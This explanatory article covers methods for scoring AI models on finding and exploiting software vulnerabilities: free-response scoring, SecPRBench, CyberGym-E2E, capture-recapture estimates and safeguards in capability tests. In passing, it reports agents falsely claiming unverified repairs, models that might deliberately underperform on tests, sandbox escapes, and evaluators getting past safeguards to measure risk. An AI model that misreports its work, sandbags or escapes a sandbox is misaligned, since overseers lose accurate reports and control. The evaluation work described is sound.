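Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest F1. Kolega.Dev, a specialised security scanner, is sixth on F1 but first on F2 and F3. Pellew and Raza disclose that they develop Kolega.Dev, and they have released their labels, scanner outputs and scoring code so that others can check the results. They argue for F3 because an attacker needs only one undetected flaw, while a false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time. That argument is reasonable for some users, but choosing F3 also puts their own product first.

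Going by the published rates, Kolega.Dev found about 547 of the vulnerabilities and raised about 863 false alarms, while Sonnet found about 337 and raised about 92. Kolega.Dev thus found about 210 more vulnerabilities but raised about 770 more false alarms, or about 3.7 for each additional vulnerability. A team that considers a miss more than 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer Kolega.Dev on code like this.

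Missing results, rather than skill or threshold, explain part of Sonnet's lower hit rate. It produced results for only 23 of the 26 projects, and the scoring counts every vulnerability in the other three as a miss. Another scanner, GitHub's SecLab Taskflow Agent, found fewer than 8% of the vulnerabilities because it examines only three to five threat categories per project. Its F3 of 8.4 mainly reflects this narrow search.

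The test projects also have about one vulnerability for every 30 lines of code. Pellew and Raza acknowledge that ordinary software has far fewer, and this affects the ranking. If vulnerabilities were a tenth as common, and each scanner kept the same hit rate and raised as many false alarms per line, Kolega.Dev's precision would fall to 6% and Sonnet's to 27%. Their F3 scores would be about 36 and 46, so Sonnet would lead even on the score that favours hits. On these assumptions, Sonnet takes the lead once vulnerabilities are about a fifth as common as in the test. Kolega.Dev might raise fewer false alarms per line in ordinary code, since suspicious but harmless lines are probably more common in a project designed to be insecure. Only a test on ordinary code could show which scanner is better there.

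## Scoring open-ended searches of whole codebases

In most of the tests described so far, a model judged functions that an evaluator had picked out. An agent that searches a whole repository (a project's complete collection of code) chooses which files to open and can return any number of findings. The evaluator can still count hits and misses among the known flaws, but not correct rejections, because there is no list of the harmless places that the agent considered and passed over. Without that count, the evaluator can't calculate a false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate d′ and c.

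Dividing a project into functions and treating every safe function without a finding as a correct rejection can understate an agent's false-alarm rate. *Empirical plots*, a textbook chapter on scoring how radiologists read images, rejects a similar shortcut, which divides the area of an image by the area of a lesion. Lesions differ in size, some regions are more likely to contain them, and readers don't look equally hard everywhere. The same problems arise when agents search code. Suppose an agent opens 500 of a project's 10,000 safe functions and wrongly flags 50. This method would give a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, although the agent wrongly flagged 10% of the safe functions it read.

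The list of known flaws is also incomplete, so a finding that matches none of them may be a false alarm or a real flaw that nobody had recorded. In *Active-SWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents look for bugs without a bug report, experts compared the agents' validated bugs with the recorded ones. Only 48% of Claude Opus 4.8's validated bugs matched a recorded bug, and 9.6% of GPT-5.5's did. Scoring against the record alone would have counted about nine in ten of GPT-5.5's real bugs as false alarms.

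### Free-response scoring

Hearing researchers met the problem of the missing count in 1961, when they asked listeners to press a button whenever they heard a faint tone in noise. The listeners didn't know how many tones would come, so the number of presses was unpredictable. Radiologists face the same task, since an X-ray may show several lesions or none. Chakraborty's *The FROC paradigm and visual search* explains the scoring method that they adopted, called free-response scoring. The reader marks every suspicious spot and rates it for confidence, and the evaluator calculates two quantities:

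hit rate = known lesions marked / all known lesions

false alarms per case = false marks / all cases examined

The hit rate can't exceed 100%, but *Extracolonic Findings* points out that false alarms per case have no upper limit, because a reader can put any number of false marks on one image. For code, the "case" can be a pull request or a fixed number of lines. The evaluator counts all the code the agent had to search, including files it never opened.

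In a hypothetical example, an older agent searches 500,000 lines of code that contain 50 known vulnerabilities. It grades each finding from 1 (barely suspicious) to 4 (almost certainly a flaw).

| Lowest grade counted | Hits | Hit rate | False alarms | False alarms per 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 30% | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 25 | 50% | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 32 | 64% | 60 | 12 |
| 1 | 35 | 70% | 150 | 30 |

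A newer agent searches the same code and returns 33 findings, compared with the older agent's 185. If 28 of the 33 are hits and the other five are false alarms, its hit rate is 56%, with one false alarm per 100,000 lines. At that false-alarm rate the older agent finds 30% of the flaws. The 26-point gap exceeds its margin of error of about ±19 points, so the newer agent is better. If the newer agent had found 14 flaws with the same five false alarms, it would lie almost exactly on the older agent's curve, and a stricter threshold would be enough to explain the shorter list.

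The older agent's curve ends at 70%. Chakraborty warns that lowering the threshold does not always move a reader further along the curve. A reader can only rate the spots they noticed. The 15 flaws missing from the older agent's list have no grade, so no cutoff will recover them.

Some radiologists prefer a curve with limits on both axes. They plot the share of healthy cases with at least one false mark instead of the number of false alarms per case, and give each healthy case the rating of its most confident false mark. *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices* (2025) describes how to analyse the area under this curve. An evaluator could use this curve for pull requests that experts have found to be free of flaws, but hardly for whole projects, because large projects without flaws are very hard to find.

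### Deciding whether a finding matches a known flaw

Free-response scoring needs a rule for how close a mark must be to a lesion to count as a hit. For a round lesion 10 mm across, a radiology study might accept any mark within 10 mm of its centre. *FROC curves without arbitrary scoring of marks* objects that this distance is arbitrary, which makes the curve arbitrary too. Chakraborty advises against a rigid rule and suggests asking an independent radiologist about doubtful marks. If several marks fall on one lesion, the evaluator keeps the one with the highest rating and drops the others without counting them as false alarms. An agent that describes one flaw in four findings should likewise get one hit and no false alarms.

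Distance is a poor guide for code, because one line can raise several different suspicions. Yang, Yang and colleagues therefore ignore distance in SecPRBench, a test of whether agents catch vulnerabilities in proposed changes (*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, 2026). A finding counts only if it explains the cause of the flaw: what triggers it, which operation becomes unsafe and which safeguard is missing.

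SecPRBench has 265 real changes that each introduced a vulnerability into one of nine C, C++ and Rust projects, including Firefox, OpenSSL and curl. Yang and colleagues traced each flaw back to the change that first caused it. Most earlier tests of this kind instead created the flawed change by undoing a later repair, which draws attention to the flawed lines. For most cases, they ran the same attack input on the code before the change, after it, and after the repair, and checked that it caused the failure only in the middle version. Checks like this settled 217 cases, and people judged the other 48. The agent sees the change, its description and the whole repository, but no project history and no hint about the flaw.

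| Agent | Hit rate | Hit rate of first finding alone | Empty reports (of 265) | Findings per flawed change | Findings per repaired change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 46–56% | 5 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 45–57% | 14 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 50–58% | 1 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 47–55% | 6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 41–48% | 8 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
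| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 44–46% | 41 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 43–46% | 42 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 20–27% | 53 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The first four agents are too close to rank. The third column has ranges because it wasn't always clear from the grading which finding had earned the credit.

GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 sol found. It also reported nearly twice as many findings and submitted far fewer reports with no findings. Its first finding was correct in 45–57% of cases, compared with 44–46% for GPT-5.6 sol, so a lower reporting threshold may explain part of its lead. We can't tell how much from the published results because they don't include a count of false alarms.

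### Why the agents missed flaws

The eight agents missed 779 flaws in total. In 68% of these misses, the agent filed a finding in a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. In another 22% it opened such a file and reported nothing, and in 9% it reported only on other files. The agent failed to open the right file in only 1.5% of misses. However, the change nearly always pointed to that file, so this low rate is weak evidence of how well agents search a whole project.

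A nine-line change to curl introduced one of the missed flaws by leaving a request pointing into memory that the program frees when the connection closes. All eight agents reported on the right file. Four wrote that the program failed to release the memory, and the three GPT models called the line a logic bug. Scoring by location would have counted all of these reports as hits.

A stricter threshold can't explain such misses, since the agent did report something. A more lenient prompt might not help either, because the agent has already settled on another explanation. Some of the rejected findings may be real flaws of another kind, and Yang and colleagues did not recheck them all. The hit rate fell from 70% for flaws involving one file to 39% for those involving five or more.

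### Two security harnesses

Yang and colleagues also tested two harnesses (the prompts, tools and filtering steps around a model) built for security work. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 sol's hit rate from 55.8% in an ordinary coding harness to 47.5%. With Codex Security, the model missed 31 flaws it had found in the ordinary harness, returning no finding on 21 of them, but found nine it had missed there.

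This looks mostly like a higher threshold. The number of findings per change fell by about 29%, from 1.7 to 1.2. Discarding 29% of the ordinary harness's findings at random would have left roughly 105 hits, but Codex Security had 126. Less work doesn't explain the drop in findings, because Codex Security produced more than three times as much output per change and opened a relevant file in every case it missed. We can't tell whether it also changed skill without a count of false alarms.

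Anthropic's Defending Code harness had the opposite effect. On the 260 changes it completed, it raised Claude Opus 5.5's hit rate from 73.8% to 81.5% and the number of findings per change from 2.5 to 8.4. That is about 77 additional findings for each additional flaw, although some of these may be duplicates or real flaws that nobody had recorded. The first finding was right no more often than before, as far as the published upper limits show. The harness found six flaws that none of the eight agents had caught in an ordinary harness, but it listed each among 14 to 32 findings.

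### What the repaired changes show about false alarms

SecPRBench pairs each flawed change with a repaired version, but its scoring rule prevents these pairs from supplying the false-alarm rate that a repository search lacks. The judge credits a finding only if it describes the original flaw and the flaw is present in the code. A correctly repaired change no longer contains the flaw, so an agent gets a negative verdict even if it wrongly reports that the flaw remains. No agent got a positive verdict on any repaired version, but this follows from the rule and doesn't show that the false-alarm rate was zero. Yang and colleagues explain that measuring false alarms would require separately checking whether the agent reported that the repaired flaw remains.

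Agents reported at least one finding on between 60% and 97% of the repaired changes, depending on the agent. These findings don't reliably measure false alarms, because some may describe other real flaws.

The companions do give some evidence that correct diagnoses depend on the flaw itself. When an agent's only finding on the flawed change was correct, its report on the companion was empty 44% of the time, compared with 16% when that finding was wrong. An agent that merely reacted to risky-looking code would have little reason to return an empty report more often after a correct diagnosis.

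### Errors by the judge

SecPRBench uses Claude Opus 5.5 to judge whether each finding matches the known flaw, because having people check thousands of findings would be expensive. Before seeing the findings, Opus writes three to six conditions that distinguish the flaw from similar ones nearby. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the same verdict as Opus on 96.9% of 2,143 reports. Yang and colleagues then checked 25 cases in which the two judges disagreed and sided with Opus in 21. They also checked 25 random cases in which the judges agreed and found every verdict correct, though a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 11% in such cases.

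Opus was also one of the models tested. Replacing Sonnet with Opus as judge changed only seven of Opus's own results, four up and three down, so there is no sign of bias towards its own results.

A lenient judge favours agents that report many findings, because each additional finding could be mistakenly matched to a flaw. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect findings, an agent that files 8.4 findings per change gets undeserved credit for about 8% of the flaws it misses, compared with about 2.5% for an agent that files 2.5. Evaluators should therefore check both accepted and rejected findings by hand, especially when two agents' reports differ greatly in length.

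### When the agent never looked

An agent searching a whole codebase may fail to report a flaw because it never read the relevant code. Echo's comparison of three models included a flaw that lets 512 bytes of bad input crash a service. Smith (2026) reports in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* that GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for a different kind of attack, and Claude Mythos 5.1 found the flaw. A list of findings would not show the difference between the first two models, because neither reported the flaw.

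An evaluator who has the agent's logs can split the hit rate into three parts:

hit rate = share of flaws whose code it opened × share of those that it recognised × share of those that it reported

Suppose a project has 100 known flaws. An older agent opens the code containing 80 of them, correctly describes 60 in its notes and reports 45. A newer agent opens the code containing 50, correctly describes 45 and reports 43. Their hit rates are nearly the same, but the older agent recognised 75% of the flaws in the code it opened and the newer one recognised 90%. Asking the newer agent to report more freely would gain at most two flaws, while making it search more of the project could gain many more.

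The 90% may overstate the newer agent's skill, since the agent might have opened only the files with the most obvious flaws. The fairest check is to give both agents the same functions directly. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* did this for one bug. The open model Qwen 3.6-plus identified the faulty function in one of eight attempts when given the whole file, and identified the bug in seven of eight when given only the function. Supplying a single function removes most of the searching but also suggests that the code is flawed, so the evaluator should supply safe functions in the same way and count the false alarms.

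Each cause of silence responds to different changes in the test.

| Why the agent reported nothing | What the logs contain | Larger search budget | Flawed function supplied directly | Prompt that asks for every suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never looked | No sign that it opened the code | More hits | More hits | Little change |
| It looked but did not recognise the flaw | The code, but no description of the flaw | Little change | Little change | Little change |
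| It recognised the flaw but withheld it | A correct description of the flaw | Little change | Little change | More hits |

These are tendencies, and a prompt that asks for every suspicion may also make an agent search longer. Logs can also be misleading. Yang and colleagues note that they don't always record what a helper agent read, and a model can open a file without attending to the relevant line.

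Kodus, a company that sells AI code review, examined its own logs in *We ran 20 experiments to improve AI code review recall* and found that most of the bugs it couldn't account for were in code the reviewer had read. In one case, the reviewer traced a user-supplied URL to Ruby's Kernel#open command and discussed other risks nearby, but never identified that the command could make a network request. In another test, a policy that made Gemini Flash read more of each change raised the share of known bugs among its initial suspicions from 37% to 53%, but the number that reached the final review fell from 34 to 31 because later steps filtered them out.

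Some of those later losses had nothing to do with judgement. In one run the reviewer raised ten findings, but the user received none because a broken component had rated them all medium severity and the system delivered only high-severity ones. An evaluator who saw only the empty review would have wrongly blamed the model.

### How much more searching finds

Kodus also ran its reviewer several times on each change and merged the results. A single pass found 72 of 136 known bugs with 170 false alarms, and the repeated passes found 84 with 328. Of the 170 additional findings, 12 (7%) were known bugs, compared with 30% of the findings from the single pass. The repeated passes added about 13 false alarms for each additional known bug, although some of these may be real bugs missing from Kodus's list. The gain of 12 bugs is only about twice the swings of about six that Kodus saw between runs of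 the same setup.

To remove false alarms, Kodus had several verifiers vote on each finding. The list of findings is finite, so this step can be scored with the two-by-two table again. The vote kept 52 of 83 real bugs (63%) and 159 of 294 false alarms (54%), so d′ is 0.22, with a margin of error of about ±0.31. The verifiers shortened the list but showed no clear ability to tell real bugs from false alarms.

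Repeated runs help because an agent can follow a different path through the code each time. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* tested 50 models ten times each on 50 published vulnerabilities. The best model found an average of 26.7 of the 50 per run. An 80% chance of finding at least 45 would cost $41 in repeated scans with that model, but less than $1 with a mix of cheap models. The test deliberately used vulnerabilities that models find on some runs and miss on others, so it exaggerates the benefit of rerunning a model on ordinary flaws. The costs leave out the time people spend reading the additional false alarms.

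The same study found that results varied more than they would if every trial had the same chance of success. This affects how much additional runs will find. If an agent has a 50% chance of finding each flaw on every run, three runs together will find 87.5% of the flaws on average. If it has a 90% chance of finding each flaw in one half and a 10% chance of finding each flaw in the other, a single run still finds 50% on average, but three runs find only 63.5%. An evaluator should therefore measure the gain from several runs instead of calculating it from one.

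Agreement between runs also helps show which findings are real. In *Snyk VulnBench JavaScript 1.0*, 134 of the 158 Claude findings that matched a reference flaw appeared in all five identical runs. Of the 161 findings across all models that matched no reference flaw, 80 appeared in only one run of five and 22 in all five. The reference flaws came from Snyk's own scanner, so they may be the easiest kinds to recognise, and an unmatched finding isn't necessarily false. An evaluator comparing two models should run each several times and publish the spread, since single runs could easily differ by chance.

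### More flaws in one file

A model can also stop searching too early within a single file. *MultiVulnBench* (Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues) planted between zero and nine vulnerabilities in each of 20,000 files and asked five models from 2024 and 2025 to list every type present. Hit rates fell sharply as the number of vulnerabilities rose, while precision stayed near 100%. An earlier version of the study, *Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), gives detailed results, including these for Llama-3.3-70B. The third column is calculated from the published hit rates.

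| Planted flaws per file | Hit rate, C | Flaws found per file, C | Hit rate, Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 0.9 | 51% |
| 3 | 62% | 1.9 | 40% |
| 5 | 54% | 2.7 | 51% |
| 9 | 46% | 4.2 | 59% |

Pushkar and colleagues describe the models as giving up after finding a few issues. But Llama found more flaws in C files when the files contained more, so it wasn't stopping at a fixed number. On Python files, its hit rate was higher with nine flaws than with one.

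The fall may have other explanations. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, planted the flaws, and it may have failed more often when it had to insert nine at once. If so, some "misses" were flaws that didn't exist. Gupta and colleagues also found that some groups of files contained too narrow a range of flaw types, which inflated the scores. Precision near 100% is surprising for models of this generation and suggests that the flaws Qwen did manage to plant were fairly obvious.

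To test directly whether a model stopped early, an evaluator can repair the flaws it reported and run it again on the same file. If the model now reports flaws it left out before, it was able to recognise them. Second runs on the unrepaired file, as a control, would show how many of the new findings come from ordinary variation between runs.

### Checking findings that match no known flaw

To count false alarms in a real project, experts have to judge the findings that match no known flaw. If there are too many to read, they can check a random sample. Suppose an agent has 200 unmatched findings and experts confirm 15 of a random 50. Then about 60 of the 200 are real, with a margin of error of roughly ±22, and about 140 are false alarms. The experts shouldn't know which agent produced a finding, and the evaluator should sample both agents' findings the same way.

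A non-random sample of findings can mislead. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms had checked only 1,900 of Claude Mythos Preview's 23,019 findings. About 91% of the checked findings were real, but most of them appear to be ones the model had rated high or critical, so the same share may not hold for the rest. Results also differ between projects and users. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks saw about 30% false positives across its products with three models, and that the rate fell once the models had information about the code they were searching.

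An evaluator doesn't need to know how many flaws a codebase contains to compare two agents that search it. If the older agent finds 36 confirmed flaws and the newer one finds 24, the newer one's hit rate is two thirds of the older one's, whatever the total. The evaluator can then compare confirmed flaws at the same number of false alarms per 100,000 lines. The evaluator needs the total only to judge how many flaws the agents missed.

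Planting flaws in a codebase is one way to estimate how many real ones it contains. If an agent finds 24 real flaws and 30 of 50 planted ones, it has found 60% of the planted flaws, which suggests there are about 40 real flaws in total. This assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. If they are easier, the true total is higher than the estimate.

### Estimating the number of undiscovered flaws

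Capture-recapture estimates the total number of flaws without planting any. Ecologists use it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many in the next catch are marked. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how software engineers have long applied it to code inspections, treating each inspector's list as a catch. If one reviewer finds 30 flaws, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists, the second reviewer found 40% of the first one's flaws. If the second reviewer also found 40% of all flaws, the total is 20/0.40 = 50.

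The statistician Anne Chao extended the method to items that differ in how easy they are to find. Suppose each issue has its own chance p of turning up in any one model's search, and t models search independently. Let f₀, f₁ and f₂ be the numbers of issues found by no model, exactly one and exactly two. Their expected values are sums over all issues:

f₀ = Σ (1 − p)ᵗ

f₁ = Σ t × p(1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹

f₂ = Σ [t(t − 1)/2] × p²(1 − p)ᵗ⁻²

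By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a general rule about sums of products, the square of Σ p(1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹ is at most Σ (1 − p)ᵗ multiplied by Σ p²(1 − p)ᵗ⁻². Putting f₀, f₁ and f₂ into this inequality gives:

f₀ ≥ [(t − 1)/t] × f₁² / (2f₂)

The two sides are equal if every issue is equally easy to find. If some are harder to find than others, the formula gives too low a number, so it is a lower bound.

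Of the 121 distinct issues in Echo's study, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two and one by all three. With t = 3, the number of undiscovered issues is at least (2/3) × 100²/(2 × 20) = 167. Adding the 121 found issues gives a lower bound of about 288 issues in total, so the three models together would have found at most 42% of them. Chance alone gives the estimate of 288 a 95% range of about 210 to 420.

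The calculation assumes that every listed issue is real. False alarms usually appear on only one list, so they raise f₁ and inflate the estimated total. Echo tried to exploit the 55 issues that the models had rated high or critical, and Smith reports that 13 of them, or 24%, didn't work at all. If 24 of the 100 single-model issues were false, the estimate would fall from 288 to about 193.

It also assumes that the evaluator recognises when two models describe the same flaw. If ten of the 100 issues counted as found by only one model were really five flaws that two models had described differently, the estimate would fall to about 224.

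Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Models with similar training may overlook the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. This effect can be strong, as SecPRBench shows. Its 265 flaws are known in advance, and the eight agents together missed 23 of them, whereas independent searches with the same hit rates would have missed fewer than one. Part of that gap arises because some flaws are harder to find than others, and part may come from errors by the judge. Models that specialise in different kinds of flaw would push the estimate up, because their lists would overlap less than independent ones. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) reports that a similar formula contributed to an overestimate of the number of documents in a data source.

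Echo ran each model only once per project, so its figures can't separate differences between models from differences between runs. Three runs of a single model might also have overlapped very little. Running each model several times would separate the two and show whether issues that only one model reported turn up again.

Agreement between models doesn't prove that an issue is real either. According to IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), all three models flagged eight of the 446 raw findings, and Echo's filtering removed seven of those eight. Keeping only unanimous findings would have left only one issue that passed the filter and discarded the 120 others that did.

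## Judging dangerous capability when a model reports little

A developer choosing a bug-finding tool needs to know how well it performs at the operating point where it will normally run. A safety evaluator needs to know how much harm somebody could do with the model, which depends on the best performance a determined user could get from it. In the earlier hypothetical test of strict and lenient prompts, the new model caught 36 of 100 vulnerable functions when asked only for flaws it was certain of, and 89 when asked for anything suspicious. A developer who plans to use the strict prompt should judge the model by the 36, but the safety evaluator should use the 89. The lenient prompt also produced 40 false alarms, but an attacker can often test reports on a private copy of the program and discard the ones that fail.

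A model's score is a lower bound on its capability, so a model that scores low may be able to do better. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Mythos Preview completed one of these simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, while every other model completed it in none. No successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. At that rate, an attacker would need about four attempts on average to succeed.

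### Tests that run the model's answer

Evaluators can ask a model for an input that makes the program fail, and then run that input, rather than rely on the model's verdict. *CyberGym* (2025) does this with 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 projects. The agent gets the code and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that crashes the original program but not the repaired one. Because the description reveals that a flaw exists and roughly what it is, the test measures how well an agent can trigger a flaw, not whether it would have noticed one.

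*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) removed the hints. It uses 920 flaws in 139 projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. In half of the tasks, the project has more than 613,000 lines of code. The agent must find a flaw, write an input that triggers it and repair the code. It can retry until it has used 90 minutes or $10. The evaluators use sanitizers to decide whether an input worked. Sanitizers add checks to a program and stop it when it misuses memory.

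The table shows how far the agents got. Each column counts only the tasks that passed the previous one.

| Model | Input crashes the program | Repair stops that crash and the project's tests still pass | Repair also stops the crash from the original flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

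The figures in the last column are much lower because agents often found and repaired a flaw other than the original one. Shi and colleagues count these cases as successes, and a safety evaluator should too, since an attacker can use any flaw. Counting only the original flaw would cut GPT-5.4's success rate from 66% to 22%.

Running the input also catches false claims of success. Shi and colleagues found failed runs in which the agent claimed, without checking, that it had repaired the code. But the scores don't include a false-alarm rate, because nobody counts the inputs that did nothing.

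### When a wrong attempt costs nothing

The best threshold, derived earlier, depends on the penalty for a false alarm divided by the penalty for a miss. If a wrong attempt carries no penalty, that ratio is zero, and the model should pursue every suspicion that has any chance of being right. In the formula c* = ln β*/d′, β* becomes zero and c* falls to minus infinity, whatever the model's skill.

Suppose an agent suspects five places in a program, and its chances of triggering a flaw in them are 60%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10%, all independent. If it tries only places where it is more likely than not to succeed, it tries just the first and has a 60% chance of triggering a flaw. If it tries all five, its chance of triggering at least one is about 80% (1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9³), even if it would report few or none of these suspicions to a maintainer.

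A limit on attempts makes the agent selective again. With only two attempts, it should try its two most promising suspicions, and its chance of success falls to 72%. A limit on spending has a similar effect, and it disadvantages expensive models most. Removing the $10 limit raised the share of tasks in which Opus 4.6 triggered a crash from 39.7% to 66.3%. That is within the margin of error of GPT-5.4's 67.9% with the limit, although GPT-5.4 might also have done better without it.

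An evaluator should therefore check whether the score was still rising when the test ended. Shi and colleagues report that, without a cost limit, Opus 4.5 found and repaired a flaw in 13.9% of tasks within 30 minutes, 23.2% within 60 and 34.1% within 90. The last half hour added more than the one before it, which doesn't fit their description of diminishing returns from longer runs and suggests that 34.1% is probably well below what the model could reach.

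Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, stayed at 10.6% between 60 and 90 minutes, though it was capable of more. When Shi and colleagues restarted the failed tasks with a summary of the previous attempt and an explanation of why it failed, Sonnet's rate rose to 15.4% and Opus 4.5's to 41.2%. They credit the feedback rather than the second attempt, because agents that fail a task once mostly fail it again without guidance.

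Agents can also give up before they reach any limit. An agent that does this applies its own threshold, since it has decided that its remaining ideas aren't worth trying. Shi and colleagues found runs that ended after a few failed hypotheses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 measures early stopping on ExploitBench, where models try to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Each attempt earns up to 16 points, one for each capability the model gains. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 points when left alone and 12.61 when the harness told it to keep trying each time it stopped early.

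The evaluator imposes a very strict threshold on every model by requiring a crash. An agent gets no credit for a flaw it recognises but can't trigger. The selection of flaws has a similar bias, because Shi and colleagues dropped candidates whose triggering input didn't behave as expected.

Many serious flaws cause no crash. CyberGym-E2E covers memory errors in C and C++ but not web flaws, logic bugs or concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs violate the unwritten rules of how a program should behave and rarely cause a failure that automated tools detect. They also seem harder for agents to recognise. In SecPRBench, the earlier test of proposed code changes, Yang and colleagues found that agents caught about half of the logic errors on average, compared with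 nearly three quarters of the memory errors. A score based on crashes is therefore weak evidence about a model's ability to find, for example, a missing permission check.

### Scores on recent models

The original CyberGym has become too easy for the best models. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Epoch AI lists Opus 4.6 at 74%, following a revision in a later system card. The model was the same, and the margin of error with 1,507 tasks is only about ±2.4 percentage points, so most of the rise from 67% to 74% must come from a change in the setup or scoring.

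Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning scores are about as high as the test's flaws allow. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the intended vulnerability, and frontier models cause a crash in at least 95% of tasks if crashes from any vulnerability count. Anthropic has since dropped the test from its system cards.

Anthropic now uses an internal test, also called OSS-Fuzz, in which the model must find a flaw without clues and then exploit it. The September version has about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The table combines results from Anthropic and Epoch AI.

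| Model | Triggered at least a crash | Runs in which the model took control of the program's execution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 76.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

Mythos 5.1 found slightly fewer flaws than Mythos 5, but the gap of 1.3 percentage points is within the margin of error of about ±3.9 points. The last three models may be equally skilled at finding flaws, or the remaining targets may be too hard for any of them within the test's limits.

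The models differ much more in their ability to exploit flaws. In a test with known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 built a working exploit in 98.0% of trials, Mythos 5 in 88.4% and Opus 5 in 52.4%. An evaluator who looked only at how many flaws the models found would miss a large increase in danger. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding vulnerabilities.

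### Explanations for a low score

A low score on a test of dangerous capability can have several causes, each of which an evaluator can check.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Low skill | The score stays low with lenient prompts, large budgets and safeguards off, and the model can't tell vulnerable code from its repaired version |
| Strict threshold | A lenient prompt raises both hits and false alarms, or the logs describe real flaws that the model never reported or tried to trigger |
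| Little search | The score keeps rising with more time or money, or the agent stops with most of its budget unspent |
| Refusal | The model declines in writing, and a version trained without refusals scores higher |
| Safeguards that divert requests | Records show that another model answered, and the score matches that model's and rises with safeguards off |

A model could also underperform deliberately. One sign of this would be a score that jumps after a little extra training, too little to have taught the skill.

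Refusals can easily make a model look both less skilled and stricter about what it reports. Suppose Model A from the earlier example, with 80 hits and 40 false alarms, refuses half of all requests at random. If the evaluator counts a refusal as "nothing reported", the model gets 40 hits and 20 false alarms. Its d′ falls from 1.09 to 0.59 and its c rises from −0.29 to 0.55, although its judgement of the code hasn't changed. Leaving out the refused items would restore the original values in this case. But leaving them out could bias the result if the model refuses mainly when code looks dangerous, so the evaluator should also test a version that doesn't refuse.

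Safeguards outside the model can lower a score without leaving a written refusal. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable is open to the public and has stricter safeguards, while Anthropic limits Mythos to vetted users. On most interfaces, requests that Fable's safeguards flag go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that these safeguards were triggered throughout its tests of cyber capability, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on those tests. On the OSS-Fuzz test, this would mean a crash rate of about 61.5% for Fable, compared with 78.7% for Mythos 5.1.

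The safeguards can affect other tasks too. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports a 5.1 percentage point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and attributes it to cyber safeguards that fired on tasks unrelated to hacking. It also describes users who thought in July that Fable 5 had become less capable, when a safeguard was actually sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

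Differences in test results between versions of a public model can therefore reflect a change in safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes the newer pair as one underlying model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. If Fable 5.2 finds more bugs than Fable 5.1 in a public test, the evaluator has to find out how many answers came from Opus 4.8 before crediting the new model with greater skill.

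Whether to test with safeguards on or off depends on whose access concerns the evaluator. Anthropic turned them off for the results above because it wanted to assess the underlying model and what vetted users can do with it. To assess the risk from public access, evaluators have to leave the safeguards on and try to get past them. A single run with ordinary prompts isn't enough, since a determined user will try many approaches.

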